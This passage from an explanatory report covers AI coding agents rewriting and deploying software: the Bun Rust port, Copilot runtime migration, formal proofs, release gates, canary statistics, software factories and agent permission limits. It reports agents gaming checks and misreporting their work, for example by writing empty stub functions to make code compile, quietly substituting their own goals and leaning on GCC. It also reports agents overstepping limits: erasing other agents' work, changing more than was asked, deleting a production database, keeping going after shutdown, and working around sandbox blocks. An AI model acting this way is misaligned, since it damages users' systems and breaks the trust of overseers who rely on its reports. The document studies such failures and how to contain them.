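Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He tried the process on 3 files before running it on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 agents were working in four copies of the codebase. One agent wrote each change, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was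 wrong.

At first, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents split up by component and fixed before working through the failing tests. Bun's test suite was already written in TypeScript, so it could run unchanged against the new version. It makes over a million checks on each of the main operating systems. Two days after the first CI run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May the full suite passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the rewrite.

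The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions (faults the old version did not have), all since fixed. One involved the list in which Bun stores long file names. The Zig version had room for 8.4 million, but an agent had left a placeholder value in the Rust code that cut the limit to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Another came from a type of check that looks almost identical in the two languages. Zig always runs the code inside the check, but Rust leaves both the check and the code inside it out of the released version. One such check contained a step that Bun's development server needed, so the server failed for some users even though the programmers' test builds worked.

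But the new version fixes 128 bugs. In one test that builds the same project 2,000 times, the old version ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed the switch. Willison checked whether his own copy of Claude Code used the Rust version and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it.

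GitHub took a more gradual route in its Rust rewrite of the Copilot runtime, the harness that runs its coding agent's sessions, tools and model calls. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not practical before agents. Engineer's Codex (2026) reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that the team replaced one component at a time in the main codebase and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes a bridge that let the old and new code call each other, and counts 128 pull requests, which works out at more than 6,000 lines each.

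The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains a common problem in rewrites: while one group copies the old program, others keep adding features to it, and those need copying too. This can turn a nine-month estimate into more than two years. Bun avoided the problem because its agents finished before much could change, and GitHub avoided it because its team kept developing the same codebase that the agents were converting.

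A gradual rewrite seems safer for a live service because each release exposes users to only a small amount of new code, and faults are easier to trace. Sumner preferred to rewrite everything at once because a gradual rewrite needs temporary connecting code that somebody must later remove. He could take that risk because Bun's users choose when to upgrade and could still use the last Zig version. A company running a payment service doesn't have that protection. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft moved Copilot Cowork's runtime from Python to Rust while the service was live.

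### How much the engineers steered

GitHub advertised its port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub led the port, but his teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that let programs in other languages use the runtime. Toub estimated that he spent about three weeks of working time on the port, spread over the three and a half months. Jovanović also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines.

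Sumner was more closely involved. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output, looking for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the agents' instructions and left them to fix the code. For example, about two minutes into the full run, agents sharing a copy of the codebase began setting aside and erasing each other's unfinished work, so Sumner banned the git commands that caused this. Later, when he asked for all the components to compile, the agents began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

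Carlini intervened least once his agents were running, and he did it almost entirely through the tests.

All three engineers knew a great deal about what they were asking for. Sumner had written the first version of Bun alone over a year, and he drew on five years of experience with that code in his three-hour conversation about the translation. A team that had inherited Bun might not have got the same result for $165,000.

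The engineers also kept control of the decisions that affected users. Carlini's agents could push straight to the shared code, but no one depended on that code. Before merging the new Bun, Sumner himself checked that the tests were running and had not been skipped, and he tried a number of commands by hand. He then merged it but did not release it, because he was not yet confident enough to give it to everyone. In everything important, Bun's agents stayed on the first rung of the scale of authority set out earlier, since they proposed an enormous change and a person accepted it.

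### Where the right answers came from

In each of these projects, people had settled what the software should do before any agent started. C has a published standard and decades of test suites. Bun and the Copilot runtime had older versions that already did what users expected. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing program acts as a specification, but warns that agents miss its hidden behaviour. Bun's limit on the number of file names was hidden because nobody had written a test with more than 270,272 of them.

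Cursor's agents built a database that passed a test suite they could not see. They did have SQLite's manual, which describes what a query should return in nearly every case, and the models had probably seen SQLite in training too. So agents can work without a ready-made way to check their output if the specification is detailed enough for them to build their own checks, but someone must still have decided beforehand how the software should behave.

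This pattern may partly reflect which results are easy to report. A team can say that its program passes 100% of an established test suite, and everyone understands the result. No equivalent number exists for a good new product. OpenAI's million-line internal product suggests that agents can build something large without an older program to copy, but outsiders have no fixed standard for judging whether it is finished or correct.

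A new product usually starts with a vaguer request. Suppose a clinic asks for a booking system that will reduce missed appointments. Agents can test that a booking appears in the calendar and that two patients can't take the same slot, but not whether fewer people will miss their appointments, because that depends on patients who haven't used the system yet. They need a goal they can test in the meantime, so they might choose to send every patient a reminder the day before, and the tests for this would all pass. But if most missed appointments happen because patients can't get through by phone to cancel, the reminders will change very little.

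Lattner makes the same point about new ideas in general, which have no test suite because nobody yet knows what success would look like. Engineer's Codex adds that people tend to settle questions such as how an interface should feel, or whether a feature needs to exist, by trial and error. An agent can easily produce versions to try, but someone who knows what the product is for has to recognise which ones are wrong.

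Agents substituted their own targets even in projects with good oracles. In the Bun project, they met the request for code that compiled by writing empty functions. Carlini had asked for a C compiler with no dependencies, but the agents' compiler called GCC to boot Linux on a PC. In TheBotCompany's typesetting project, an agent changed the goal from identical output to similar-looking output. People noticed the first two substitutions because they knew what they had wanted and read what the agents had done. A vague request gives people much less to compare the result against, so an agent's substitute can easily pass for a reasonable interpretation.

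But most new products have some parts with clear right answers. The clinic's include preventing double booking and copying its old patient records into the new system, where a program can compare the copies with the originals. Agents could reasonably work on those parts with little supervision while someone at the clinic tracks missed appointments.

### Proof as a stricter check

A formal proof can show that a program has a certain property for all inputs, whereas a test tries only particular ones. The proof derives the property from the code and a description of the machine. It is written in a language that a small program, the proof checker, can verify step by step, and the checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

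A proof checker is an unusually good oracle for agents, because it gives a definite answer and it is very hard to get a wrong proof past it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote 13 million lines of proof in 11 days and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. That is about seventeen times the length of the new Bun, which was also written in 11 days. To trust the result, a mathematician has to check that the final statement and the definitions behind it express Fermat's theorem, but nobody has to read the 13 million lines.

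Software has rarely been formally verified, because writing the proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that it produced 180 million lines of proof.

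The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Fuzzing is effective but can't try every possible input. Sumner's team has run fuzzers on Bun's parsers 100 billion times, but a ten-byte input has 256¹⁰ possible values, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, so that many runs could try only one in twelve trillion. Good fuzzers choose their inputs cleverly and do much better than this ratio suggests, but Anthropic says Claude still found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

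EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that researchers took existing fuzz tests for the libraries and restated the expected outcome of each as a mathematical property. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover the compiled program, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct.

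The proofs also depend on a description of the machine, which assumes a RISC-V processor, Linux behaving in a specified way, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. Running the same library on an ordinary PC processor, inside a server that handles many requests at once, falls outside those conditions. Claude also had to patch bugs in some of the libraries before it could complete the proofs. In those cases the proof covers the patched version, and users get no benefit until they install it. Claude failed on some targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications so that others can try.

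Proving that a library does not crash under certain conditions is valuable if the library opens files from strangers, but it doesn't show that the library's results are correct. A date-reading library that turned every date into 1 January 1970 would still pass. Proving that it reads dates correctly would require someone to write a correct specification of every date format it accepts. Agents can help draft the specification, but a proof checker can only confirm that the program matches it, not that the specification expresses what people wanted.

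Similarly, an agent could prove that the login page always locks an account after five wrong passwords in a row, but a stranger could still lock out the account's owner by entering five wrong passwords.

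## How does a change reach live users without a person pushing it?

Companies were releasing software automatically long before agents wrote any of it. In continuous deployment, an ordinary program builds each merged change, releases it to a small share of users (a canary), and then releases it to everyone unless a measurement looks wrong. People write the rules in advance, so nobody has to approve each release.

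Under continuous deployment, a merged change goes to production automatically. An agent with permission to merge can therefore in effect release to production without holding any production credentials, even though releasing is two rungs above merging on the five-rung scale. The stages between the merge and the full release then have to protect users.

A feature flag, a setting that keeps new code switched off until someone turns it on for some or all users, partly separates deployment from release. In *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026), Will Larson of Imprint, a credit-card company, describes merging 170 pull requests in his busiest seven days, nearly all written on the company's own agent harness. About 150 went straight to production, but not all of those were switched on for customers. Imprint also lets agents propose new configuration values, and a person approves each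 one. But a flag controls only the code behind it. If the lockout change also alters the accounts table, that alteration takes effect on deployment whether the flag is on or off.

### The gates on the way

A fairly complete release path has seven gates.

| Gate | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Required checks | Code that doesn't compile, fails a test or matches a known insecure pattern | Anything the tests don't cover, and clashes with other unmerged changes |
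| Merge queue | Changes that pass separately and fail together | Clashes that no test covers |
| Build | Missing files and incompatible libraries | Wrong behaviour in a program that builds |
| Test release | A service that won't start, a missing setting, a database change that fails | Faults that need real data or full load |
| Canary | Frequent faults under live traffic | Rare faults, and faults that take days to develop |
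| Health checks | A shift in any measurement that someone chose to watch | Wrong answers that look like normal responses |
| Wider release | Overload, and faults confined to one region | Faults that nobody measures |

The merge queue matters more as the number of agents grows. Suppose one agent renames the database field that counts failed logins while another adds a security report that reads the field under its old name. Each change passes its tests because neither agent's copy of the code contains the other's change. A merge queue orders approved changes and tests each one together with everything ahead of it, so the report fails in the queue and never reaches the main branch.

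A merge queue that tests one change at a time, for 20 minutes each, can merge at most 72 changes a day. Faster queues test several combinations of changes at once or group changes into batches. But if one change in a hundred is faulty, a batch of 50 contains at least one faulty change about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and the queue then has to find it.

A queue can also stop. mabl (2026), a company that sells software-testing tools, reports losing a day at a time to breakdowns in its merge queue. The worst breakdowns happened when four harmless-looking details of its build machines coincided, one of them a limit of five new machines per request. The agents could still write code during these breakdowns, but none of it could ship.

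The build gate also ties the running program to one exact revision. If each environment builds its own copy, the tests may have covered a slightly different program from the one customers use. People also need to be able to look up which revision is live. *I Built the Factory* (paddo, 2026) describes an operation with 12 repositories and 30 services where agents wrote most of the changes. Finding out what was in production once took a person and three tools. A deployment caused a short outage on the same day, and the connection went unnoticed until someone investigated. In response, paddo built a tool that puts every deployment on a timeline. One agent writes a brief on the deployment's risks, and a second agent challenges it.

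### What a small canary can detect

Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, spread evenly, and sends 1% of them to a canary running the new version. The canary handles 10,000 requests a day, or about 417 an hour. If the new version has a bug that breaks one request in a thousand, the canary will produce 417 × 0.001 ≈ 0.42 broken requests an hour on average. About two times in three it will produce none in the first hour (e^−0.417 ≈ 0.66), so an hour of canary traffic will usually not reveal the bug.

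Real services also produce errors without a new bug. Suppose the old version already fails one request in a thousand, perhaps because another company's payment system sometimes times out. If a bug in the new version doubles that rate, a small canary will produce too few errors to show the increase reliably.

| Traffic sent to the new version | Requests | Expected errors without the bug | Expected errors with the bug |
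|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for one hour | 417 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1% for one day | 10,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 10% for one hour | 4,167 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| 100% for one hour | 41,667 | 42 | 83 |

If the pipeline stopped any release whose canary had two or more errors in the first hour, it would catch this bug about 20% of the time and would also stop 7% of healthy releases. Waiting a full day, with a limit of 16 errors, would catch the bug 84% of the time and stop 5% of healthy releases. Sending 10% of traffic to the new version gives evidence faster, but it exposes ten times as many customers to the bug in the meantime.

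Long canaries are harder to run when agents produce many changes. A service that receives 150 changes a week and runs one canary at a time can give each change about 67 minutes. Its team can put several changes into one canary, which makes a fault harder to trace, or accept that bugs of this size will get through. On full release, the bug breaks 1,000 requests a day. A team running a page of film recommendations might reasonably accept that for the sake of speed, but a payment service would need longer canaries.

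The arithmetic also depends on the bug occurring at random and producing an error. A bug that locks out only customers with accented letters in their passwords might not appear in the canary. A bug that shows the wrong price with a normal success code would never add to the error count, however much traffic the canary received.

### Health checks at Meta

The canary exposes the new version to traffic, but the rollout also needs a check on whether the measurements are good enough to continue. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system for this, the Service Health Checker, which every code or configuration change that enters production has to pass.

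A change usually goes first to a pre-production tier that handles copies of live traffic. It then moves into production in phases, starting with a few machines or one small region. Between phases, the deployment pipeline requests a pass-or-fail result from the checker. If the change fails, most pipelines return to the previous version, and some pause and alert an engineer.

Each check combines a measurement, such as the share of requests that fail, with a threshold and a rule about when to run. The check's author writes the query once, and the system fills in which machines have the new version and which have the old one, so the same check works on a 1% canary and on a whole region.

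The threshold can be a fixed limit. In one of the paper's examples, a service must keep failed requests below 1%. The bug in the canary example would pass that check at any stage because it only doubles the error rate to 0.2%. KL and colleagues find it more useful to compare the new version with a control group of machines still running the old one. With enough requests, that comparison can reveal the doubling, and a busy evening doesn't distort it because both groups get busier together.

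The last part of a check lists the phases it applies to. Authors can leave a check out of the smallest canaries, where there is too little data to judge. That is sensible given the numbers above, but the first customers to receive a change may then have the fewest checks protecting them.

Meta's main difficulty has been false alarms. Each one delays a release and the others waiting behind it, and engineers who see many false alarms stop investigating them. Meta therefore began labeling every verdict right or wrong based on what happened afterwards, such as whether someone tried the same change again after a rollback. It also built a tool that runs a proposed check on 30 days of past measurements, so its author can see which incidents the check would have caught and which false alarms it would have raised.

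Over a year, the false-positive rate across all services fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers classified 500 random failures by hand and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low. The paper doesn't define the rate exactly. If it is the share of healthy phases that fail a check, and phases are independent, the chance of a false stop in a healthy four-phase release fell from about 40% to 10%. If it is the share of failures that are false, the effect on a typical release is much smaller.

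A more serious gap is that KL and colleagues don't report how many bad changes still get through. They write that the checker prevents a significant number of incidents each year, but they give neither that number nor the share it misses. The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to loosen a check, which can also let more bad changes through. They know this, and the replay tool shows both effects, but the fall in false alarms to 2.7% doesn't by itself establish that Meta's users are safer.

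KL and colleagues also found that every new service starts with default checks for things like processor load, memory and crashes, and that most owners never changed them. An agent that sets up a service will probably keep the defaults too unless its instructions mention them, and those defaults don't measure whether customers can log in. The most painful faults, they found, often cross from one service to another. The lockout might leave the login service healthy but flood the password-reset service with requests. Meta's checker now looks up which services depend on each other and runs the related services' checks as well.

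Meta is also testing, on about 5% of services, a machine-learning model that predicts how likely a deployment is to fail. In early results, the model recommended thresholds about 30% looser without missing more faults, but service owners don't use it yet. In the long term, Meta wants checks to tune themselves, so that the rules for stopping a release would change without a person in most cases. Barnes and colleagues did not find this in any system they examined.

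### From a specification to a running function

A few research systems handle the whole process for very small programs, from written request to deployed code. *Spec2FaaS* (Lupini, Russo Russo and Cardellini, 2026) uses seven agents to write and deploy serverless functions, which are short pieces of code that a cloud platform runs on request while managing the servers itself.

An assistant agent reads the request and asks for clarification if it is unclear. An entry-point agent then sets the function's name and inputs. A coder uses these to write the function, and a test designer uses them to write tests without seeing the code. A test executor runs the tests and sends any failure to a debugger, for up to ten attempts. The last agent wraps the finished function in the form the platform expects, chooses its memory and processing power, and deploys it. An average run took about six and a half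 minutes and cost $3.20.

Lupini and colleagues tested the system on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python exercises with about 764 reference tests each. The agents deployed 154 functions, and 148 of those (90% of the exercises) ran without an error. The paper treats this percentage as the best measure of the system's practical value. But only 69 of the 148 gave correct answers on the reference tests, so 79 incorrect functions were live and responding to requests.

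The agents' own tests were a large part of the problem. The coder wrote 86 of the 154 functions correctly on the first attempt. The tests passed 55 of the 68 faulty ones. They also failed 18 correct ones, and the debugger then broke 13 of those. It repaired none of the 13 faulty functions it received, so debugging reduced the number of correct functions.

Weak tests can't explain everything. The coder, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 158 of the 164 exercises right when Lupini and colleagues tested it alone, but only 86 in the full system before any test had run. The paper doesn't investigate why, but two other agents handled the request before the coder did, and one of them chose the function's inputs. They may have dropped details from the request, or the coder's functions may no longer have fitted the reference tests.

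Newer models would surely do better. The model that wrote the tests produced accurate ones for 74% of exercises, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 95% in a separate trial. The more lasting problem is what a canary measures. It would not have stopped most of the 79 faulty functions, because they ran without crashing, and a new function has no old version to compare it with.

The scope is also narrow. None of the functions stored data, depended on another service or replaced something people already used, and deployment was a single call to a research platform. The paper describes an earlier system, LLM4FaaS, which turned people's descriptions of smart-home routines into deployed functions using one model and no debugging step.

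### What companies have automated

Companies that run software factories automate different stretches of the path, and some of them sell the parts.

*How we built a software factory that builds itself* (Webster, 2026) describes Chunk factory, the pipeline used at CircleCI, which sells CI services. An engineer approves a plan, then agents write, test and review the change until the pull request is ready to merge. In the three repositories that contain the factory's own code, merged pull requests rose from 21 a week in June to 164 a week in November, and the factory opened 130 of those 164. In one of the three, the median time to merge fell from 23.1 hours in August to 0.9 hours in November. A company-wide review agent has checked more than 5,000 pull requests and approved nearly 3,900.

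These are large improvements, but they come mostly from a team building a tool for its own use, which is about the most favorable setting for a factory. Several of the components are also CircleCI products, including the isolated environments and a service that selects which tests to run. Anthropic, whose models CircleCI uses, promotes CircleCI's Chunk agent in a customer case study as a way to fix CI problems with little human involvement.

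Tessl, which makes tools for developing software with agents, has gone further by letting some changes merge without its staff ever knowing they exist. The abstract of *A Software Factory Build Report* (QCon AI, 2026), a talk that Tessl's Simon Maple is due to give on 16 December, describes this practice. It also reports that Tessl's software factory merges over 1,000 pull requests a week and that maintenance agents raise issues about the factory itself. The abstract doesn't give the share of changes that staff never know about or how often those changes cause faults.

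Twill, a referral service, has two engineers. Agents write most of its code and a merge queue merges whatever passes CI, but a person still makes each release, several times a week. Cate, one of the engineers, reports in *Is the software factory working?* (2026) that merged pull requests grew 24-fold in six months while the share that added features fell from 66% to 16%, so feature changes grew about sixfold (24 × 16 ÷ 66). The share for guardrails, such as tests and automatic checks, tripled to 36%. Cate explains that guardrail work is mechanical and easy to hand to many agents, while two people can direct only a limited number of features.

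Companies that don't sell products to programmers tend to have a person approve code before it is merged. At Delivery Hero, a food-delivery company, a system named Herogen takes tasks from the company's tracker, writes the code and tests it. A group of agents running on both Claude and Gemini reviews the result, and then a person makes the final check. Anthropic reports in another case study that Herogen produces more than 100 merged pull requests a day. In an interview with Spotify's chief architect about the company's use of Claude, Anthropic states that AI now writes 73% of Spotify's pull requests.

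Fathima gives more examples in *How to Build an AI Software Factory*, written for Firecrawl, which sells web data to agent developers. Stripe starts a fresh environment for an agent in about ten seconds and gives its agents access to roughly 500 internal tools. At Spotify, a model that judges the agents' work rejects about a quarter of their sessions. Faire, a wholesale marketplace, requires two human reviews of every agent-written pull request. Fathima's definition of a software factory includes a person at the merge gate, so it would exclude Tessl's.

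| Operator | What it sells | Furthest step without a person |
|---|---|---|
| CircleCI | CI services and agent tools | Proposing, once a person has approved the plan |
| Delivery Hero | Food delivery | Proposing |
| Stripe | Payment services | Proposing, by Fathima's definition |
| Spotify | Music streaming | Proposing, by Fathima's definition |
| Faire | Wholesale trade | Proposing |
| Twill | Referrals | Merging |
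| Tessl | Tools for development with agents | Merging, for some changes |
| Imprint | Credit cards | Deploying merged code, often switched off |

Salesforce, which sells business software and agents, uses the strongest wording. It describes autonomous tools that write code, review pull requests and drive deployments. "Driving" could mean anything from starting a fixed pipeline to deciding whether a canary release may continue, and these require very different amounts of trust. At Imprint, the automatic step is the fixed pipeline, so an agent doesn't need to judge the live service.

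### How common is unattended merging?

In public projects in 2025, changes very rarely reached live users without a person pushing them. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 finished pull requests involving five AI coding tools, most of them from the middle of that year. An automated account merged 54 of them. A person had reviewed 33 of those first, and the other 21, or 0.07% of the total, had no recorded review.

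Chung and Hassan treat the 0.07% as an upper limit on merges that agents decided for themselves, since a person may have set up a rule that merges any change once its tests pass. The limit applies only to merges under accounts that their method recognised as automated. An agent that merges with its owner's credentials appears in the log as the owner, so Chung and Hassan can't distinguish the two in their data.

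The same data also show that a pull request merged by a person hasn't necessarily been reviewed. About three-quarters of the pull requests made with OpenAI's tools, which were 70% of the sample, reached a final outcome without any recorded review. Nearly all of those that were merged are logged as merged by a person. Some of those people may have read the code carefully without leaving a comment, and others may have merged it unread. A recorded review also proves little about how carefully someone read the code, because a thirty-second approval is recorded the same way as one given after an hour of reading.

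Figures from 2026 are much larger, but they count merges, which is a different measure. *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes how Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring live software, roughly doubled its merges on its busiest weekdays. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 code changes a day on average in May and over 30,000 a day as of September.

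The second number is closer to a record than to an average. Willison's post about the article describes an Anthropic chart that shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th. At 17,000 a day, a merge happens about every five seconds. At that rate, the tools for storing and merging code became the bottleneck, and a team of seven built a replacement for git. CI alone fetches a copy of the code about 25 million times a day.

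Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, before the steepest growth (AI Brief, *Claude now writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code*, 2026). Anthropic also makes heavy use of adversarial review, in which a model searches a change for flaws. Willison quotes Anthropic's warning that these reviews can be short-sighted, and that skilled engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of the new system to handle hypothetical problems.

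But a count of 30,000 merges doesn't show whether people read all of those changes or almost none. A team can also raise its count by splitting the same work into smaller changes. To find out who made the decisions, Chung and Hassan would need each project's rules on who must review a change, its merge-queue settings and the permissions of its automated accounts. GitHub shows a project's protection rules only to its administrators, so for now outsiders can count merges but must rely on companies to report how many a person approved.

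## How are the agents' permissions limited?

A team can keep an agent out of the production database by instructing it to stay out or by withholding any credential that opens the database. Withholding the credential is more reliable, because an agent that has it will usually, but not always, follow the instruction. Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the possible damage depends on what an agent is able to do, and that a warning in the prompt removes none of those abilities.

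Agents often do more than the user wanted without disobeying any instruction. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on routine operations jobs, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, with the prompts that ask a person to approve each step turned off. Each of the 69 jobs had 32 versions, nearly all of which left the action or its target unclear. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or more than it needed to. Agents were barely more hesitant when the wording pointed to a shared or production system. Clearer requests would probably lower these rates, but the agents were mostly guessing what the user meant, and only limits on their access would have contained the wrong guesses.

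### Limits that hold whatever the agent decides

Each of the main enforceable limits leaves something open and makes the agent somewhat less useful.

| Limit | What it stops | What it lets through | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed files | Changes outside the agent's workspace | Bad code inside the workspace, and reading any file left visible | Failed installations |
| Restricted network | Traffic to unlisted addresses | Data sent to a listed address that accepts uploads | Missing libraries and documentation |
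| Separate identity | Use of a person's or another agent's permissions | Misuse of the agent's own permissions | More accounts to manage |
| Short-lived, narrow credential | Later use of a stolen key, and actions outside its scope | Harm within its scope before it expires | Renewals, and failures in the middle of long tasks |
| Tool allow-list | Calls to unlisted tools | Anything a general tool, such as a command line, can do | Tasks that need an unlisted tool |
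| Protected branch | Direct changes to the shared code | A faulty change that meets the required conditions | Waiting for checks and reviews |
| Separate environments | Test credentials that open production | Damage to anything the two environments share | A second copy of the service |
| Spending and time caps | Endless loops | One destructive command, which costs almost nothing | Unfinished work |

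In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much the file and network limits hindered coding agents. They ran 12 agents on 89 command-line tasks, first with full access and then in increasingly strict sandboxes. The strictest sandbox sent all network traffic through a proxy that allowed only 205 listed domains. It also made the system folders read-only and ran the agent as an ordinary user who could not become an administrator. Every program the agent started inherited these limits, so the agent could not escape them by launching a script.

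In the strictest sandbox, the success rates of all 12 agents fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their costs rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose the least, but its success rate fell by 18 points. Seven tasks needed something the sandbox forbade, so no agent could have finished them. On the other 82, success rates fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

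The agents rarely gave up when the sandbox blocked them. On two closely examined tasks, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source because the ready-made version was out of reach. The agents learned of the limits only through error messages. A short list of the limits in the prompt would probably have saved some of this work, so it is worth writing instructions even for rules that the software enforces.

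A team can also predict which tasks agents will complete less often in a sandbox. When a task's known solution still ran there without changes, the average success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. When the solution didn't run unchanged, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A team could therefore test a proposed sandbox by replaying last month's finished changes in it before putting agents there.

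These figures measure the sandbox's overhead, not how well it protects against harm. The sandbox left every file readable, so an agent could still have read a password stored in an old configuration file.

Most tokens work for whoever holds them, and *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the theft and reuse of tokens among the main threats to teams of agents. This is one reason to keep credentials narrow and short-lived. If a token can only open pull requests in one repository and expires after fifteen minutes, a thief can do little with it in that time and nothing afterward. These limits don't stop an agent from opening many bad pull requests before the token expires.

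If each agent has its own identity, operators can withdraw one agent's access without affecting the others, and can see afterwards which agent did what. *Delegation Without Trust* proposes going further, by making every agent's authority traceable through each handover to a grant from a person. Agents that use their owner's account, as some in Chung and Hassan's data may have done, leave no such trail.

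Withdrawing access is difficult when agents work for hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a check at the start of a task can't catch permissions revoked later, so revoking a permission has to interrupt agents already at work. The paper also describes orphaned agents, which keep running after someone shuts down their supervising agent.

Separate environments protect production only if the credentials are separate too. In 2026, an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies.

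Caps are the easiest limits to enforce because software can check them by counting. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call before it runs and blocks it if the agent has used up its quota, regardless of the model's output. Arora and colleagues recommend that every team also specify a maximum number of attempts and a deadline, because someone should decide deliberately whether to keep trying. Lo and colleagues state that their checks don't control what a permitted tool does internally and offer no guarantee if the rules change between the check and the action.

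### Loop Engineering at MewDesign

*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen et al., 2026) describes how the makers of MewDesign, a commercial AI design product, combine several of these limits. Their agents hand work to each other through the project's GitHub records rather than in conversation. Each agent runs as a separate loop that wakes when the records show work for it, reloads them, acts, writes down the result and stops.

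Every loop has a contract with six parts. For the loop that releases changes to the test environment, they are roughly as follows:

- **Trigger:** what must be true before the loop starts. The review of the latest revision has no open findings, and no other test release is under way.
- **Context:** what the loop must reload on every run. This includes the request, the approved plan, the latest revision and the state of the test environment.
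- **Authority:** what it may do. It may merge one approved revision and start a test deployment.
- **Verifier:** what counts as evidence of success. The right version is running, the service is healthy and a short user test passes.
- **Stop condition:** what makes it halt. Examples are a changed revision, an ambiguous approval or a missing check.
- **Write-back:** what it records. It saves the approval it used, the exact revision it merged and its evidence, or the reason it stopped.

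The verifier was included because a deployment system once accepted a request before the running service had changed. An accepted request therefore no longer counts as a finished release.

The team chose five loops because each needed a different boundary on its authority.

| Loop | Job | What it must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Issue Planner | Investigates a request and publishes a plan | Write the code or approve its own plan |
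| Approved Builder | Implements the approved plan in its own copy of the code | Expand the scope, reuse an old approval or merge release branches |
| Preview Guardian | Reviews the latest revision against the plan and tests | Silently rewrite branches it doesn't own |
| Test Release Controller | Merges an approved revision and releases it for testing | Release to production or accept a request as proof of completion |
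| Master Reconciler | Updates the records after people finish a production release | Merge into the production branch or authorise a release |

A person must approve the exact plan before building starts, and must later approve the exact revision before it goes to the test environment. The system treats each approval as a receipt, r. The receipt records who approved what action, on which target, for which version and within what scope, along with the time and whether anyone has used it yet. If G is the current state of the project and H(G) is its latest revision, the rule is:

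valid(r, G) ⇔ trusted(r.actor) ∧ r.target = target(G) ∧ r.version = H(G) ∧ allowed(r.action, r.scope) ∧ ¬r.consumed ∧ fresh(r, G)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In words, an approval is valid only if all six of these conditions hold:

1. It came from someone on the list of approvers.
2. It names this piece of work and this environment.
3. It names the revision that is now the latest.
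4. The requested action is within its scope.
5. Nobody has already used it.
6. It has not expired or met another cancelling condition.

Suppose Ana approves revision 4c1 of the login lockout for testing. Ten minutes later, before the release starts, an agent corrects a spelling mistake in the error message, which creates revision 9f2. The receipt still names 4c1, but H(G) is now 9f2, so the third condition fails and the approval is void, even though the other five conditions hold. Having to approve again because of one letter is a nuisance for Ana, but it means the system doesn't need a way to tell whether a change is small enough to ignore. Size would be a poor guide anyway, because adding one character could also raise the limit from 5 wrong passwords to 50.

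Pang and colleagues trace a real change through the same process. The planning loop saved its plan at 05:17. At 05:59 a person replied with the approval phrase and some extra text. The system rejected the reply because it accepts only the exact phrase. This rule delayed approval by about two hours, until the exact phrase arrived at 08:03. At 13:52 a person approved one revision for testing, and by 14:16 the loop had confirmed that the revision was running properly.

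At 14:59 a review led to a new revision, which cancelled the earlier approval and evidence. The team then had to prepare a replacement pull request for testing. An hour later, the Preview Guardian found that the CI results attached to the replacement came from an earlier state of the code, so it stopped. The test release had presumably used up the earlier approval by then, which would have voided it even without the new revision. The Guardian's stop is more informative, because it shows that passing CI results did not carry over to code that the CI run hadn't tested.

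The published audit covers a little over two days in July 2026 and includes 50 records attached to 26 issues and pull requests. Five pull requests reached the stage where the system locks one revision for testing. Three went on to the test environment, where a source separate from the deployment request confirmed that each was running. The other two stopped before merging.

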